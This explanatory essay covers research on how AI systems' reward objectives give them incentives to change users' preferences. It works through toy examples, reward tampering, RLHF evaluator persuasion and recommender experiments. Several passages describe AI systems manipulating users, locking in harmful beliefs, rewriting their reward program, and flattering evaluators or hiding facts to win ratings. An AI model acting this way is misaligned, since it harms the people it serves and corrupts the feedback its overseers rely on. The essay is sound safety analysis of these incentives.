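Real-time reward can favour an action that every version of the person opposes. Carroll and colleagues construct a case with one state of the world and two actions. Doing nothing puts the person in θ₀ for the next step, and the influence action puts them in θ_Δ.

| | System does nothing | System takes the influence action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to θ₀ | 5 | 0 |
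| Reward according to θ_Δ | 25 | 20 |

Both versions of the person prefer inaction by 5 points, so they agree that the best policy is always to do nothing, and the case is normatively unambiguous. Over ten steps starting from θ₀, this policy gives a real-time total of 50. But the best policy under U_RT takes the influence action nine times and does nothing on the last step, for a total of 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185. It loses 5 points at each of the first nine steps, but keeps the person in a state in which they score everything 20 points higher.

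One could accept this result. If the numbers measure how happy the person feels, the person is much happier in θ_Δ, and the influence might resemble an unpleasant but effective treatment for depression. Carroll and colleagues consider whether the system should move the person to wherever they will experience the most reward. They think it should instead respect the person's autonomy, since the different versions of the person agree about what it should do.

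If developers learned the two reward functions from comparisons, the extra 20 points would be arbitrary. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, which is 5 for both versions of the person, so subtracting 20 from both of θ_Δ's scores would fit the data equally well. The best policy would then be to do nothing. Developers can ignore such a constant in ordinary reward modelling, but under real-time reward it can determine whether the system changes the person.

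Counting clicks avoids this problem, because zero clicks means the same thing for everyone. But the system can then score higher by making people more inclined to click on everything.

### Adding up the scores of different selves

Defenders of real-time reward can reply that if −100, 10 and 100 are the correct values in Bob's case, then he really is better off as a conspiracy theorist, however distasteful that seems. If he isn't better off, the values were measured wrongly. Carroll and colleagues answer that this reply works only if we can add up a person's scores over time and compare the scores of different versions of the person. Philosophers and economists have disputed both assumptions.

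Adding up the scores implies that a stretch of life is exactly as good as the sum of its moments. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher James Griffin, who criticised this "totting-up" view of well-being. One reason to doubt it is that many people would prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, even if both had the same moments in a different order. This objection applies to the other objectives Carroll and colleagues propose as well as to real-time reward, because they all sum rewards.

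Comparing the scores is a bigger problem in Bob's case. Converting him is worthwhile only if influenced Bob's 100 and natural Bob's 10 are on the same scale. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered whether someone could evaluate their life timelessly, as a whole, and concluded that in practice they could not, because people always judge from a particular time. If so, Bob has no neutral position from which to compare his two scales.

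Strotz encountered the problem in a much milder case, in which the person's tastes stay the same. At time τ, his consumer wants to maximise

Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt

C(t) is what the person consumes at time t, and u is its value to them at that time. The weight λ depends on how far t is from the present, τ. As time passes, only τ changes.

Suppose Alice gives today a weight of 1, tomorrow 0.5 and the day after 0.45. A cake is worth 6 to her if she eats it on Saturday and 10 if she waits until Sunday. On Friday she plans to wait, since waiting is worth 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 and eating the cake on Saturday is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. On Saturday she eats the cake, since eating it now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Strotz showed that people can count on keeping to such plans only if the weights fall by the same proportion each day.

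Friday's Alice and Saturday's Alice agree about how good the cake would be on each day and disagree only about the weights. Even so, Strotz concluded that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and that all the usual problems of comparing different people's well-being apply. He compared a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate until he dies and the next takes over. Real-time reward avoids the disagreement over weights by counting every moment equally. But Bob's two versions disagree about u itself, so they have less in common than the two Alices.

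Strotz had no general solution, but he would trust Mr Smith in the 1950s to decide between the interests of Mr Smith in 1960 and Mr Smith in 1970. He would worry more about decisions that bring Mr Smith immediate pleasure but leave him worse off later. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the person living through a moment is the best judge of it.

Better reward learning wouldn't necessarily put the two versions of Bob on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry formula treats more consistent choices as a sign that more is at stake. If conspiracy theorists are just more single-minded than other people, their fitted scores will be further apart. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of what a person's different selves want. Carroll and colleagues think this is a significant step forward, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and choosing new weights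 at every decision can lead to inconsistent plans.

Even with a common scale, both versions of Bob would have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose there are thirty steps and natural Bob knows how the system will use his scores. To prevent his conversion, he has to score the first conspiracy theory below −2,600, so he reports −2,700. Influenced Bob can cancel this out by raising his own score from 100 to 104, because he scores 29 steps and natural Bob scores only one. Natural Bob then has to report an even lower score, and the two can keep escalating without end. Limiting all scores to between −100 and 100 would stop this, but natural Bob's score would return to −100, which is too high to prevent his conversion.

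Carroll and colleagues treat any such lowering of natural Bob's score as strategic voting, which seems hasty. He might honestly object to all thirty steps, at −100 each, and put the full −3,000 into his first score because it is the only one that will count. Converting him would then give −3,000 + 2,900 = −100, so the system should leave him alone. But natural Bob would then be judging 29 steps that only influenced Bob lives through. The defender can get the right answer this way only by giving up the principle that each moment should be judged by the person living through it.

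## Judging the whole interaction by one version of the person

A designer can have a single version of Bob judge the whole interaction, instead of having each version judge in turn. The judge could be Bob as he is at the start, Bob as he is at the end, or a version of him that the designer considers right.

Which choice seems sensible depends on why the person changed. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economic model of how people decide what to learn before making a choice, recommends the original preferences if the change comes from giving in to temptation, and the new ones if it comes from new circumstances, such as illness or parenthood. So Alice's assistant should keep refusing fast food if her resolve has weakened, but not if she has fallen ill and can't keep anything else down. An objective that always judges by the same version of the person doesn't account for this difference.

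### The person at the start

The initial reward objective scores every step with the reward function the person had when the interaction began:

U_IR(ξ) = Σ_t R_{θ₀}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), for t = 0, …, H − 1

This approach works well for natural Bob. Over thirty steps, he scores being left alone at 300 and a feed of conspiracy theories at −3,000. Converting him can't improve the total, because influenced Bob's opinion isn't counted. The approach also allows Alice to bind her future self, since her January views still apply in June.

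All the scores come from one reward function, so developers don't have to put the scores of two versions of a person on a common scale. If they added 20 points to every score a later version gives, the best policy would stay the same. Carroll and colleagues compare this approach to what Derek Parfit called the present-aim theory, which holds that it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones.

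Reward modelling fits this objective if developers learn the reward function once and then optimise it over a long interaction. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a user called Charlie. The developers learn a reward model from his current preferences, then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations, scoring every turn with that same model. The match relies on the simplifying assumptions that giving the feedback doesn't change Charlie and that the developers keep using the model throughout conversations in which he might change a great deal. Methods that infer a reward function from demonstrations also fit, provided demonstrating a task doesn't change the person's view of it.

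If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers collect his feedback, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

### Reward lock-in

Reward lock-in means keeping a person in one cognitive state when they would otherwise have changed. Carroll and colleagues adapt the term from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society. Reward lock-in can happen to one person during their dealings with one system.

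Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the interaction begins. If the system left him alone, he would return to his natural outlook after one step. But the whole interaction is judged by Bob as he is at the start, and over thirty steps that Bob assigns a total reward of 3,000 to being constantly shown conspiracy theories and −3,000 to inaction. The best policy therefore keeps showing them to him. If he recovered by chance, it would convert him again, against his wishes at that moment. Retraining the reward model every month may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will give the same answers as the month before.

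Alice arguably wanted this kind of firmness, but she made an explicit request about her future, whereas Charlie only reported what he thought at the time. Under the initial reward objective, her request and his report have the same authority over everything that follows.

### Two robots in the same kitchen

In the Overcooked kitchen, where players come to like whichever job they do, the choice of judge can reverse what the robot does. With the game's score included, a player whose liking for onions is θ has this reward function:

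R_θ = (change in score) + θ × (onions delivered) + (1 − θ) × (plates delivered)

After delivering an onion: θ becomes (1 + θ) / 2
After delivering a plate: θ becomes θ / 2

The player again starts at θ = 0. Suppose the team makes ten dishes, with the robot doing whichever job the player doesn't. Each dish earns 25 points, so the score is 250 either way, and only the value of the player's own work differs. A player who delivers ten plates stays at θ = 0. A player who delivers thirty onions values the first at 0 but the later ones at almost 1 each.

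| Judge | Player delivers ten plates | Player delivers thirty onions |
|---|---|---|
| The player at each moment (real-time reward) | 10 | about 28 |
| The player at the start (initial reward) | 10 | 0 |

So a robot that maximises real-time reward still gains by blocking the plates, while one that maximises initial reward gains by keeping the player away from onions.

Carrying a single onion can be enough to change which task the player prefers. For one dish, carrying the onions is worth about 3θ to the player and carrying the plate is worth 1 − θ, so they prefer the onions once θ is above a quarter. The first onion raises θ from 0 to a half. Carroll and colleagues describe a player who wanders into a far corner of the kitchen and decides to carry an onion back, since it is on the way and would raise the score. A robot that maximises initial reward would block them. Even if the onion allowed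 the team to make one extra dish, blocking it would still earn more initial reward when more than 25 dishes remained, unless the robot could turn the player back to plates afterwards without losing much reward.

Carroll and colleagues worked out these behaviours by reasoning about the model, so a trained robot might not discover them. The example still shows that ignoring changes in the person doesn't make a system neutral about them, because the player's tastes affect what the player does next, which the initial judge cares about.

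### Derek the poet

The initial reward objective can also work against the version of the person it serves, rather than locking that version in. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example they call the writer's curse, adapted from Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life.

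Ambitious Derek judges every step, so the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. This turns him into unhappy Derek, who rates each further step as a poet at −10. If the change takes one step, the other 29 steps of a thirty-step interaction total −290 by his own judgement at the time. U_IR doesn't include these ratings, so the best policy would be the same even if unhappy Derek rated each step at −1,000. Maximising initial reward can therefore lead to arbitrarily bad real-time reward.

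The objective rewards getting Derek to write poetry, not changing his mind, but when he writes poetry, he hates it. More generally, the situations that score highest under θ₀ may be ones in which the person no longer has θ₀.

It isn't obvious that the assistant has done wrong. Derek wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and people often respect that kind of ambition in artists and mountaineers. But if a friend had encouraged him, people would also expect that friend to reconsider once Derek was miserable. The initial reward objective rules this out because, under it, his misery can't count as evidence about whether he should continue. Carroll and colleagues class the outcome as undesirable but stress that such labels are their own value judgements.

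### Optimising the current reward function

A similar idea came from work on AI agents that interfere with the source of their own rewards. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe an agent that pushes objects around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose the agent could push in either one diamond or three rocks, and could also rewrite the program that calculates the reward so that rocks count as positive. It would earn 3 per step by rewriting the program and collecting rocks, but only 1 by collecting the diamond as intended.

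The remedy is for the agent to evaluate its plans with its current reward function. The current program assigns −3 per step to a future with three rocks in the goal area, whatever a rewritten program would output. Several researchers had discussed this method before, and Everitt and colleagues call it current-RF (reward function) optimisation.

For a changing person, one version of the method chooses the action at time t that begins the plan with the highest value of

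E [ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + … + R_{θ_t}(s_{t+H−1}, a_{t+H−1}, s_{t+H}) ]

If the system plans once and follows that plan, this is the initial reward objective. If it plans afresh at every step, it judges each new plan by the person's current self, but still ignores how the person will change later. It would then stop encouraging Derek once he hated poetry, and it would leave Bob alone if he happened to recover. But it would still push Derek into poetry in the first place, and for as long as Bob remained a conspiracy theorist, every new plan would keep him one.

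Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward the agent observes. They look for such goals by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. Influencing something can be a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to a reward. Changes to the reward program lie on such a path in ordinary reinforcement learning, but not if the agent scores its plans with the old program.

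The method is less reliable when the reward function belongs to a person, because people act on what they want. Carroll and colleagues give an example, which they admit is implausible, of someone who always drinks one unit of water a day less than they aim for. They want to drink two units, so they drink one. The AI can make them anxious about dehydration so that they aim for three and drink two. Their original self rates this outcome 0, up from −1. Their new self rates it −5, because they still miss their target and are now anxious too.

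Here the system's action changes the person's target, the target changes how much they drink, and the drinking earns the reward. The system therefore gets its reward through changing the person, even though the judge never changes. The problem doesn't arise in the same way on the grid, because a program that counts rocks and diamonds doesn't move any rocks itself.

Everitt and colleagues also count preventing updates to a reward function as tampering. By that standard, lock-in is the same kind of failure as rewriting the program, so a designer who wants to avoid both can't just have one fixed version of the person judge the whole interaction.

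### The person at the end

The final reward objective scores every step with the reward function the person has when the interaction is over:

U_FR(ξ) = Σ_t R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), for t = 0, …, H − 1

The argument for the final reward objective is that people often understand things better in hindsight. For example, a sensational headline looks appealing until the reader clicks on it and feels cheated. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a reader who hasn't yet been disappointed scores clickbait above ordinary news. The initial reward objective therefore favours clickbait at every step, while the final reward objective favours ordinary news throughout.

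Carroll and colleagues report that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein make a similar proposal about nudges, which are attempts by governments and other institutions to steer people's choices. Under their proposal, a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew replies that this test is misleading when the nudge has manipulated that judgement.

Bob's case supports Pettigrew. Even in a one-step interaction, showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores 100, because the Bob who gives the verdict is already a believer, while doing nothing scores 10. Under real-time reward, it took three steps to make up for natural Bob's −100. Final reward doesn't count natural Bob's score, so he couldn't prevent the conversion even by scoring the first conspiracy theory at −10,000.

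The final reward objective also brings back the problem of comparing different selves. It uses a single version of the person to score each trajectory, but the system chooses between trajectories that end with different versions. Take the earlier case in which both versions prefer inaction by 5 points, but θ_Δ scores everything 20 points higher. If the system does nothing for ten steps, θ₀ scores the trajectory and the total is 50. If it does nothing for nine steps and then takes the influence action, θ_Δ scores the trajectory and the total is (9 × 25) + 20 = 245. The system therefore changes the person at the last step, purely to get higher scores for what it has already done.

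Something similar happens with Derek. The best policy encourages him to write poetry at every step except the last, when it does nothing. This is probably because leaving him alone restores his ambition, and ambitious Derek then approves of all the poetry that made him miserable.

The two objectives recommend the following policies in four of Carroll and colleagues' examples:

| | Judged by the person at the start | Judged by the person at the end |
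|---|---|---|
| Bob, who starts natural | Leave him alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
| Derek, who starts ambitious | Always encourage poetry | Encourage poetry until the last step |
| Diana, who starts tired | Leave her on the couch | Always nudge her to exercise |
| The reader of headlines | Always show clickbait | Always show ordinary news |

Carroll and colleagues approve of what the initial judge does for Bob and what the final judge does for the reader. They lean towards leaving Diana alone and are undecided about nudging her. Neither judge serves Derek well.

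### Which judge RLHF uses

In the usual form of RLHF for language models, people compare answers they have already read. This resembles the final reward objective if we treat the writing of each token (a word or part of a word) as one step of the interaction. The evaluator reads a whole answer and scores it from the state of mind it leaves them in. They then read and score the other answer in the same way, and pick the one with the higher score.

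Carroll and colleagues need two simplifications for this reading. They assume that each token might change the evaluator's preferences, which they concede stretches the idea of preference change. They also assume that the evaluator returns to the same cognitive state before starting each answer, perhaps because the job's instructions set a common starting point. The original version of RLHF, which used short video clips, would fit under similar assumptions if each clip showed a whole trajectory.

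Suppose an answer to a tax question contains an error but sounds authoritative. An evaluator persuaded by it will give it a high score, and training will make similar answers more common. Flattering the evaluator or leaving out awkward facts can earn high scores in the same way.

The same practice looks different if a step is a whole turn of conversation. Writing an answer is then a single action, and the developers train the model to maximise the score of that one answer. Carroll and colleagues call this the myopic reward objective, which has a horizon of one step:

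max E [ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

On this interpretation, a chatbot that answers many messages plans only one step ahead for each message. The main simplification is to ignore everything that happens to the evaluator while they read the answer. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the reward model represents the evaluator before the answer (θ₀) or after it (θ₁), so the modeller has to decide.

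These two descriptions of the same training run both seem useful. The token-level description explains why training might reward an answer for winning over its reader, while the turn-level description explains why training wouldn't reward an answer for making the reader easier to please next week. So a developer who wants to predict a system's influence has to specify the period over which that influence would happen.

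Changing the feedback can change the objective. If users rated whole conversations at the end, and all conversations had the same length, training on those ratings would resemble final reward with each conversation turn as a step. The judge would then be the user who had been talking to the system. In standard RLHF the judge is usually a paid evaluator, so any incentive to influence people applies directly to the evaluator, and to users only insofar as the same tactics work on them.

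Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these correspondences are informal. If the simplifications fail, the system optimises a mixture of different people's judgements, as a recommender system would. They cite a proof that, under weaker assumptions, RLHF combines different users' preferences in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every alternative a voter ranks below it. In effect, the system then optimises for one fixed set of preferences, which may not match any real person's.

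### A self chosen as correct

A designer who sides with natural Bob and energised Diana can't use the initial self for both or the final self for both. The privileged reward objective lets the designer name the judge directly:

U_PR(ξ) = Σ_t R_{θ*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), for t = 0, …, H − 1

Here θ* is the version of the person that the designer considers correct. It stays the same however the person changes, and it may never exist. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective if the chosen reward function leads to good behaviour. The choice may be easy in a simple case. For example, most people would let someone's sober self decide whether they should drive when drunk.

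For harder cases, philosophers have proposed a judge who is better informed and thinks more clearly. According to ideal observer theory, as Kawall explains, an action is right because an ideal observer would favour it, so the observer's approval is more than a reliable sign that the action is right. Roderick Firth's 1952 defence, the best known, requires the observer to know everything and to be able to imagine everything vividly. Richard Brandt's 1959 version requires someone fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, but otherwise normal. In Bob's case, this judge would know whether the conspiracy theories were true and what it is like to live as a believer and as a sceptic.

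In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a related goal for AI, which is to act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. LessWrong's reference entry on the idea describes an AI that predicts the wishes of these idealised people, repeats the process for humanity as a whole and acts on the wishes that converge. The idea concerns humanity collectively, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to one person. The problems listed in LessWrong's entry include that such a program would be extremely difficult to write and that people's values might not converge. The entry adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

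A more practical approach starts from the choices people make and tries to correct for their biases. Carroll and colleagues give *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) as an example. When someone eats a doughnut after saying they wouldn't want to, an ordinary learning method may infer that they prefer doughnuts, while one that allows for temptation can infer that they still prefer to go without.

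For example, Alice planned on Friday to save her cake for Sunday, but she ate it on Saturday. If we assume she weighs all days equally, we have to treat one of these choices as a mistake or a change of mind. Suppose instead we know that her weights are 1 for today, 0.5 for tomorrow and 0.45 for the day after. Let x be the value of the cake on Saturday and y its value on Sunday.

Friday's plan to wait: 0.45y > 0.5x, so y is more than about 1.11x
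Saturday's decision to eat: x > 0.5y, so y is less than 2x

Both choices now fit a single preference, in which the cake is worth somewhat more on Sunday. If Alice's impatience is a bias, the privileged judge ignores it and favours waiting. But the calculation doesn't show whether her extra weight on the present is a flaw in her choices or part of what she wants, so somebody had to decide that it is a flaw. The method also required the weights in advance.

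The more ambitious versions of θ* face the difficulty that Carroll and colleagues raise about a person's one true reward function. No developer can make Bob all-knowing and record his answers. The system would have to predict what ideal Bob would say, and if two developers predicted different answers, neither could check by asking him.

A defender could settle for an approximation, such as giving Bob accurate information and a night's sleep before asking him. This seems clearly better than asking him in the middle of a conspiracy video, but the better-informed Bob is still one of the reachable versions, and choosing him over the others is still a value judgement. The approximation also works best where people broadly agree on what counts as a good state of mind. Sleep and accurate information are uncontroversial, but it is harder to say whether tired Diana or energised Diana sees her evening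 more clearly.

Even if we judged by the right version of the person, the person might not keep agreeing with that version. If ambitious Derek were the correct version of Derek, the privileged reward objective would still make him a poet, and he would come to hate it.

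## Removing the system's reason to change the person

Every choice of judge so far gives the system a reason to change the person in at least one of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Several researchers have therefore tried to remove that reason instead of looking for a better judge. They hold that a system may change its user as a side effect, but should never score higher because of the change. This approach is attractive partly because nobody has to write down which tastes or political views people ought to have.

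### The person who would have existed anyway

One way to do this is to score each step by the versions of the person who would have existed without the system. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural shifts reward objective:

U_NS(ξ) = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Here P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state θ at step t if the system had always done nothing. Suppose again that Alice, left to herself, has a 30% chance of going back to fast food by June. A burger in June then scores 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 5 = −2. The score would still be −2 if the assistant spent the spring talking her into burgers, so the assistant would gain nothing by persuading her.

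Under real-time reward, adding 20 points to every score that one version of Alice gives could change the best policy. With this objective it can't, because the weights depend on the inaction policy and not on what the system does. Multiplying that version's scores by ten could still change the best policy, so the objective doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing different selves.

Natural shifts reward also avoids some reward lock-in. Suppose Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the interaction begins. Left alone, he would recover after one step, so influenced Bob judges the first step and natural Bob judges the other 29. The best policy shows him one conspiracy theory and then stops, for a total reward of 100 + (29 × 10) = 390. Under initial reward, the system would show him conspiracy theories at every step.

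This protection depends on the system planning only once. If it makes a new plan at every step, and works out Bob's natural development from his current state, it always judges the next step by influenced Bob's preferences. Each plan may be to show him one last conspiracy theory, but that theory keeps him a believer, so the system then has the same reason to show him another. Carroll and colleagues' results for repeated planning confirm that the system never stops showing him conspiracy theories.

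Two other weaknesses remain even with a single plan. Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the objective scores every step by his ambitious preferences, and the system still pushes him into a life he hates. Alice's burger scores −2 even when the assistant can see that she has changed her mind for her own reasons, because the objective gives most of the weight to preferences she no longer has.

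### A recommender tested on simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), three of whom later worked on the DR-MDP, tried a version of this idea on recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they set out to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change its users, and to train recommenders that avoid unwanted changes.

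In their model, the recommender offers a list of items at each step and the user picks one. A vector x describes each item, and a vector u_t describes the user's preferences at step t. The user's engagement with an item is the dot product x·u_t, which is high when the item suits their preferences. Users are Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of picking an item is proportional to its share of the list multiplied by exp(β x·u_t).

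Nobody can observe u_t directly. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to read the lists and choices so far and to output a probability for each preference the user might have next. The choice formula turns these probabilities into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training makes the predictions more accurate. To predict choices well, the network has to pick up how preferences move in response to what people see. It can then forecast the effects of a new recommender:

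1. Give the network a user's history and draw a preference from its output.
2. Let the new recommender produce a list, and use the choice formula to draw an item from it.
3. Add the list and the choice to the history, and repeat.

Running this loop many times shows where the users' preferences would probably end up. Running it with randomly chosen items gives the baseline, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. Ideally, the baseline would be the preferences of someone who could take in all the available content, but no such person exists.

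To measure how far a recommender moves its users from a baseline, they ask how much the user's unaffected self would have valued the items the user chose:

D = Σ_t E[ x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^safe ]

The vector u_t holds the user's preferences under the recommender, and u_t^safe holds their preferences under the baseline. D is large when the recommender has taught people to like things they would otherwise have found worthless. The researchers used the user's initial preferences, u₀, as one baseline and their preferences under random recommendations, u_t^rnd, as another. A recommender with the penalty is trained to maximise the sum of three scores, with equal weights:

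x_t·u_t + x_t·u₀ + x_t·u_t^rnd

They didn't want to rely on u₀ alone, because a system could then score well by keeping people's preferences static.

The researchers tested all this on simulated users, because checking the forecasts required knowing the users' true preferences. They adapted an economic model in which people drift towards preferences that seem convenient, given what they expect to see. They also made users choose more consistently in two regions of the range of possible preferences. A recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so it had a reason to move users' preferences there. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each.

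The table gives average total scores over 1,000 runs. The one-step recommenders considered only the next choice, and the others planned further ahead.

| Who scores the chosen items | One-step, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | One-step, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user as they are then (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user as they were at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
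| The user after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement by driving users into one small region of preferences, where they chose items they would originally have valued at roughly zero. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both baselines.

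Carroll and colleagues say that the penalty lowered engagement slightly, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%. This leaves the penalised long-horizon recommender with less engagement than the unpenalised one-step recommender, and a company that depends on clicks for revenue would probably object. The improvement in the sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that sum. It shows that the training worked, but whether the users were better off depends on whether the two baselines are good standards.

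These figures come from recommenders trained on the simulated users. A company would have to train on the learned model instead, to avoid experimenting on its customers. Trained this way, the long-horizon recommender scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the learned model estimated the score without the penalty at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made the unpenalised, more manipulative recommender look much safer than it was. The learned model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so it could serve as a warning.

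The researchers chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to change people, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Real people's preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and a network would probably need far more varied data to learn those effects. The method requires a formula for how users choose, although its predictions stayed fairly accurate in a test where the formula was somewhat wrong.

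Carroll and colleagues' later DR-MDP paper is more theoretical. They turn the natural baseline into the natural shifts objective and use examples such as Derek's to show that this objective can still lead to influence. They leave tests with real human data to future work and say it is still an open question whether current recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

### Cutting the path through the person

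A designer might want a system to ignore its effects on users' political views but still count its effects on, say, the cost of streaming video. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method for this. The paper calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to harm it through deliberate action. Political beliefs are one example. The market price of an asset is another, since the law may forbid a trading system from moving it on purpose.

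Consider a feed that can show either an ordinary post or one that provokes outrage. Its effects on clicks follow two paths:

post shown → what the user reads today → clicks
post shown → the user's political views → clicks

A system has an instrumental control incentive over something if it could earn a different amount of reward by setting that thing independently of its action's other effects. This requires a path from the system's action through that thing to the reward, as do the instrumental goals in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams. Here, one such path runs through the user's views. Suppose an ordinary post gets 4 clicks today, while an outrageous post gets 3 but makes the user's views more extreme. Tomorrow the user will click 10 times if their views stay the same and 15 times if they become more extreme.

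Ordinary post: 4 + 10 = 14
Outrage: 3 + 15 = 18
Outrage, with tomorrow's views as they would have been after an ordinary post: 3 + 10 = 13

Ordinary training favours outrage, by 18 to 14. A path-specific objective uses the last line instead, so the ordinary post scores higher, by 14 to 13. In general, the designer picks a default action ā and works out Z_ā, the value the delicate state Z would have had after that action. The system then chooses the action that would earn the highest reward if Z had that value. Over a longer interaction, the designer has to cut every causal path from the system's actions to Z, including those that pass through the rest of the world. Carroll and colleagues class this as close to natural shifts reward, since both use the person who would have existed otherwise.

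The user's views can still change. If outrage got 6 clicks today, it would win by 16 to 14 even under the path-specific objective, and the user would still become more extreme. The system would be showing outrage to get today's clicks, and the change in views would be a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this and say the method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when handled at random. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to sway them in many directions, but say that nobody knows how to prove a system is stable. Carroll and colleagues reply that many real settings don't seem stable, and cite Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated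 recommender as evidence.

The two groups' definitions differ because of this disagreement. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) show that an agent can cause an outcome intentionally only if the kind of path required for a control incentive runs through that outcome. Under the path-specific objective, the feed that shows outrage for 6 clicks has no control incentive over the user's views. It does have an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense if the ordinary post counts as inaction, because the best policy changes the user. The definition of a control incentive is narrower and more useful for explaining why the system acted as it did.

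A system can also have a control incentive without an influence incentive. Over two steps, a system that maximises real-time reward leaves natural Bob alone, because converting him would lose more reward at first than it could regain in time, so it has no influence incentive. But it would get far more reward if Bob's outlook could change without the first conspiracy theory, so it has a control incentive over his outlook.

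Path-specific objectives are also hard to calculate. A designer can't show someone an outrageous post and then record what they would have clicked the next day if they had never seen it. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects that last beyond one step, so the designer has to rely on a causal model of the user.

### Forbidding the change itself

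If side effects are the remaining danger, a designer could rule them out directly. Carroll and colleagues propose the constrained real-time reward objective, which allows only policies that leave the person's development as it would have been:

maximise E_π [ Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ] subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

Each moment's Alice still judges that moment, but the system can't choose which Alice that will be. The objective leaves Bob and Derek alone.

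It also rules out much ordinary help. In the grocery example, ordering ingredients gave Alice an 8% chance of coming to enjoy cooking. If she would have had a takeaway and stayed the same had the assistant done nothing, it can't order the groceries, however much every version of her would like them. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

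The constraint applies only to probabilities. If Alice's natural chance of relapse is 30%, the assistant could talk her into fast food in three cases out of ten and dissuade her in the other seven. The probabilities would still match, but the assistant would decide when she relapsed and could choose the occasions that brought the most reward. A designer could prevent this by requiring her development to match her natural development in every possible set of circumstances, but that would make the objective even more restrictive.

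### Looking only one step ahead

The myopic reward objective, which also describes RLHF under one interpretation, counts only the current step, so the system can't gain by changing how Bob judges later steps. It doesn't show conspiracy theories to natural Bob, because the first one would score −100. But if Bob already believes in them, each new one scores 100, so the system keeps showing them and he never recovers.

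Clickbait is a simpler case in which looking only one step ahead harms the user. Suppose a reader who still trusts the feed scores clickbait at 10 and ordinary news at 8. After one piece of clickbait, they permanently lose that trust and score clickbait at 0 and news at 2. A myopic system shows clickbait first, because 10 is more than 8, and can then score at most 2 at every later step. Over thirty steps, the total is 10 + (29 × 2) = 68, whereas showing only news would total 240.

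The three objectives recommend the following in Carroll and colleagues' examples, with ordinary news counted as inaction for the reader:

| | Natural shifts reward | Constrained real-time reward | Myopic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, who starts natural | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Derek, who starts ambitious | Encourage poetry | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
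| Diana, who starts tired | Leave her on the couch | Leave her on the couch | Leave her on the couch |
| The reader of headlines | Show clickbait | Show ordinary news | Show clickbait until the reader is disillusioned |

Researchers disagree about how long a system's planning horizon should be. Some want systems to stay myopic so that they have no reason to influence people. Others have found that even one-step systems can have such a reason, or have suggested longer horizons as a remedy. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by showing that a longer horizon has three separate effects.

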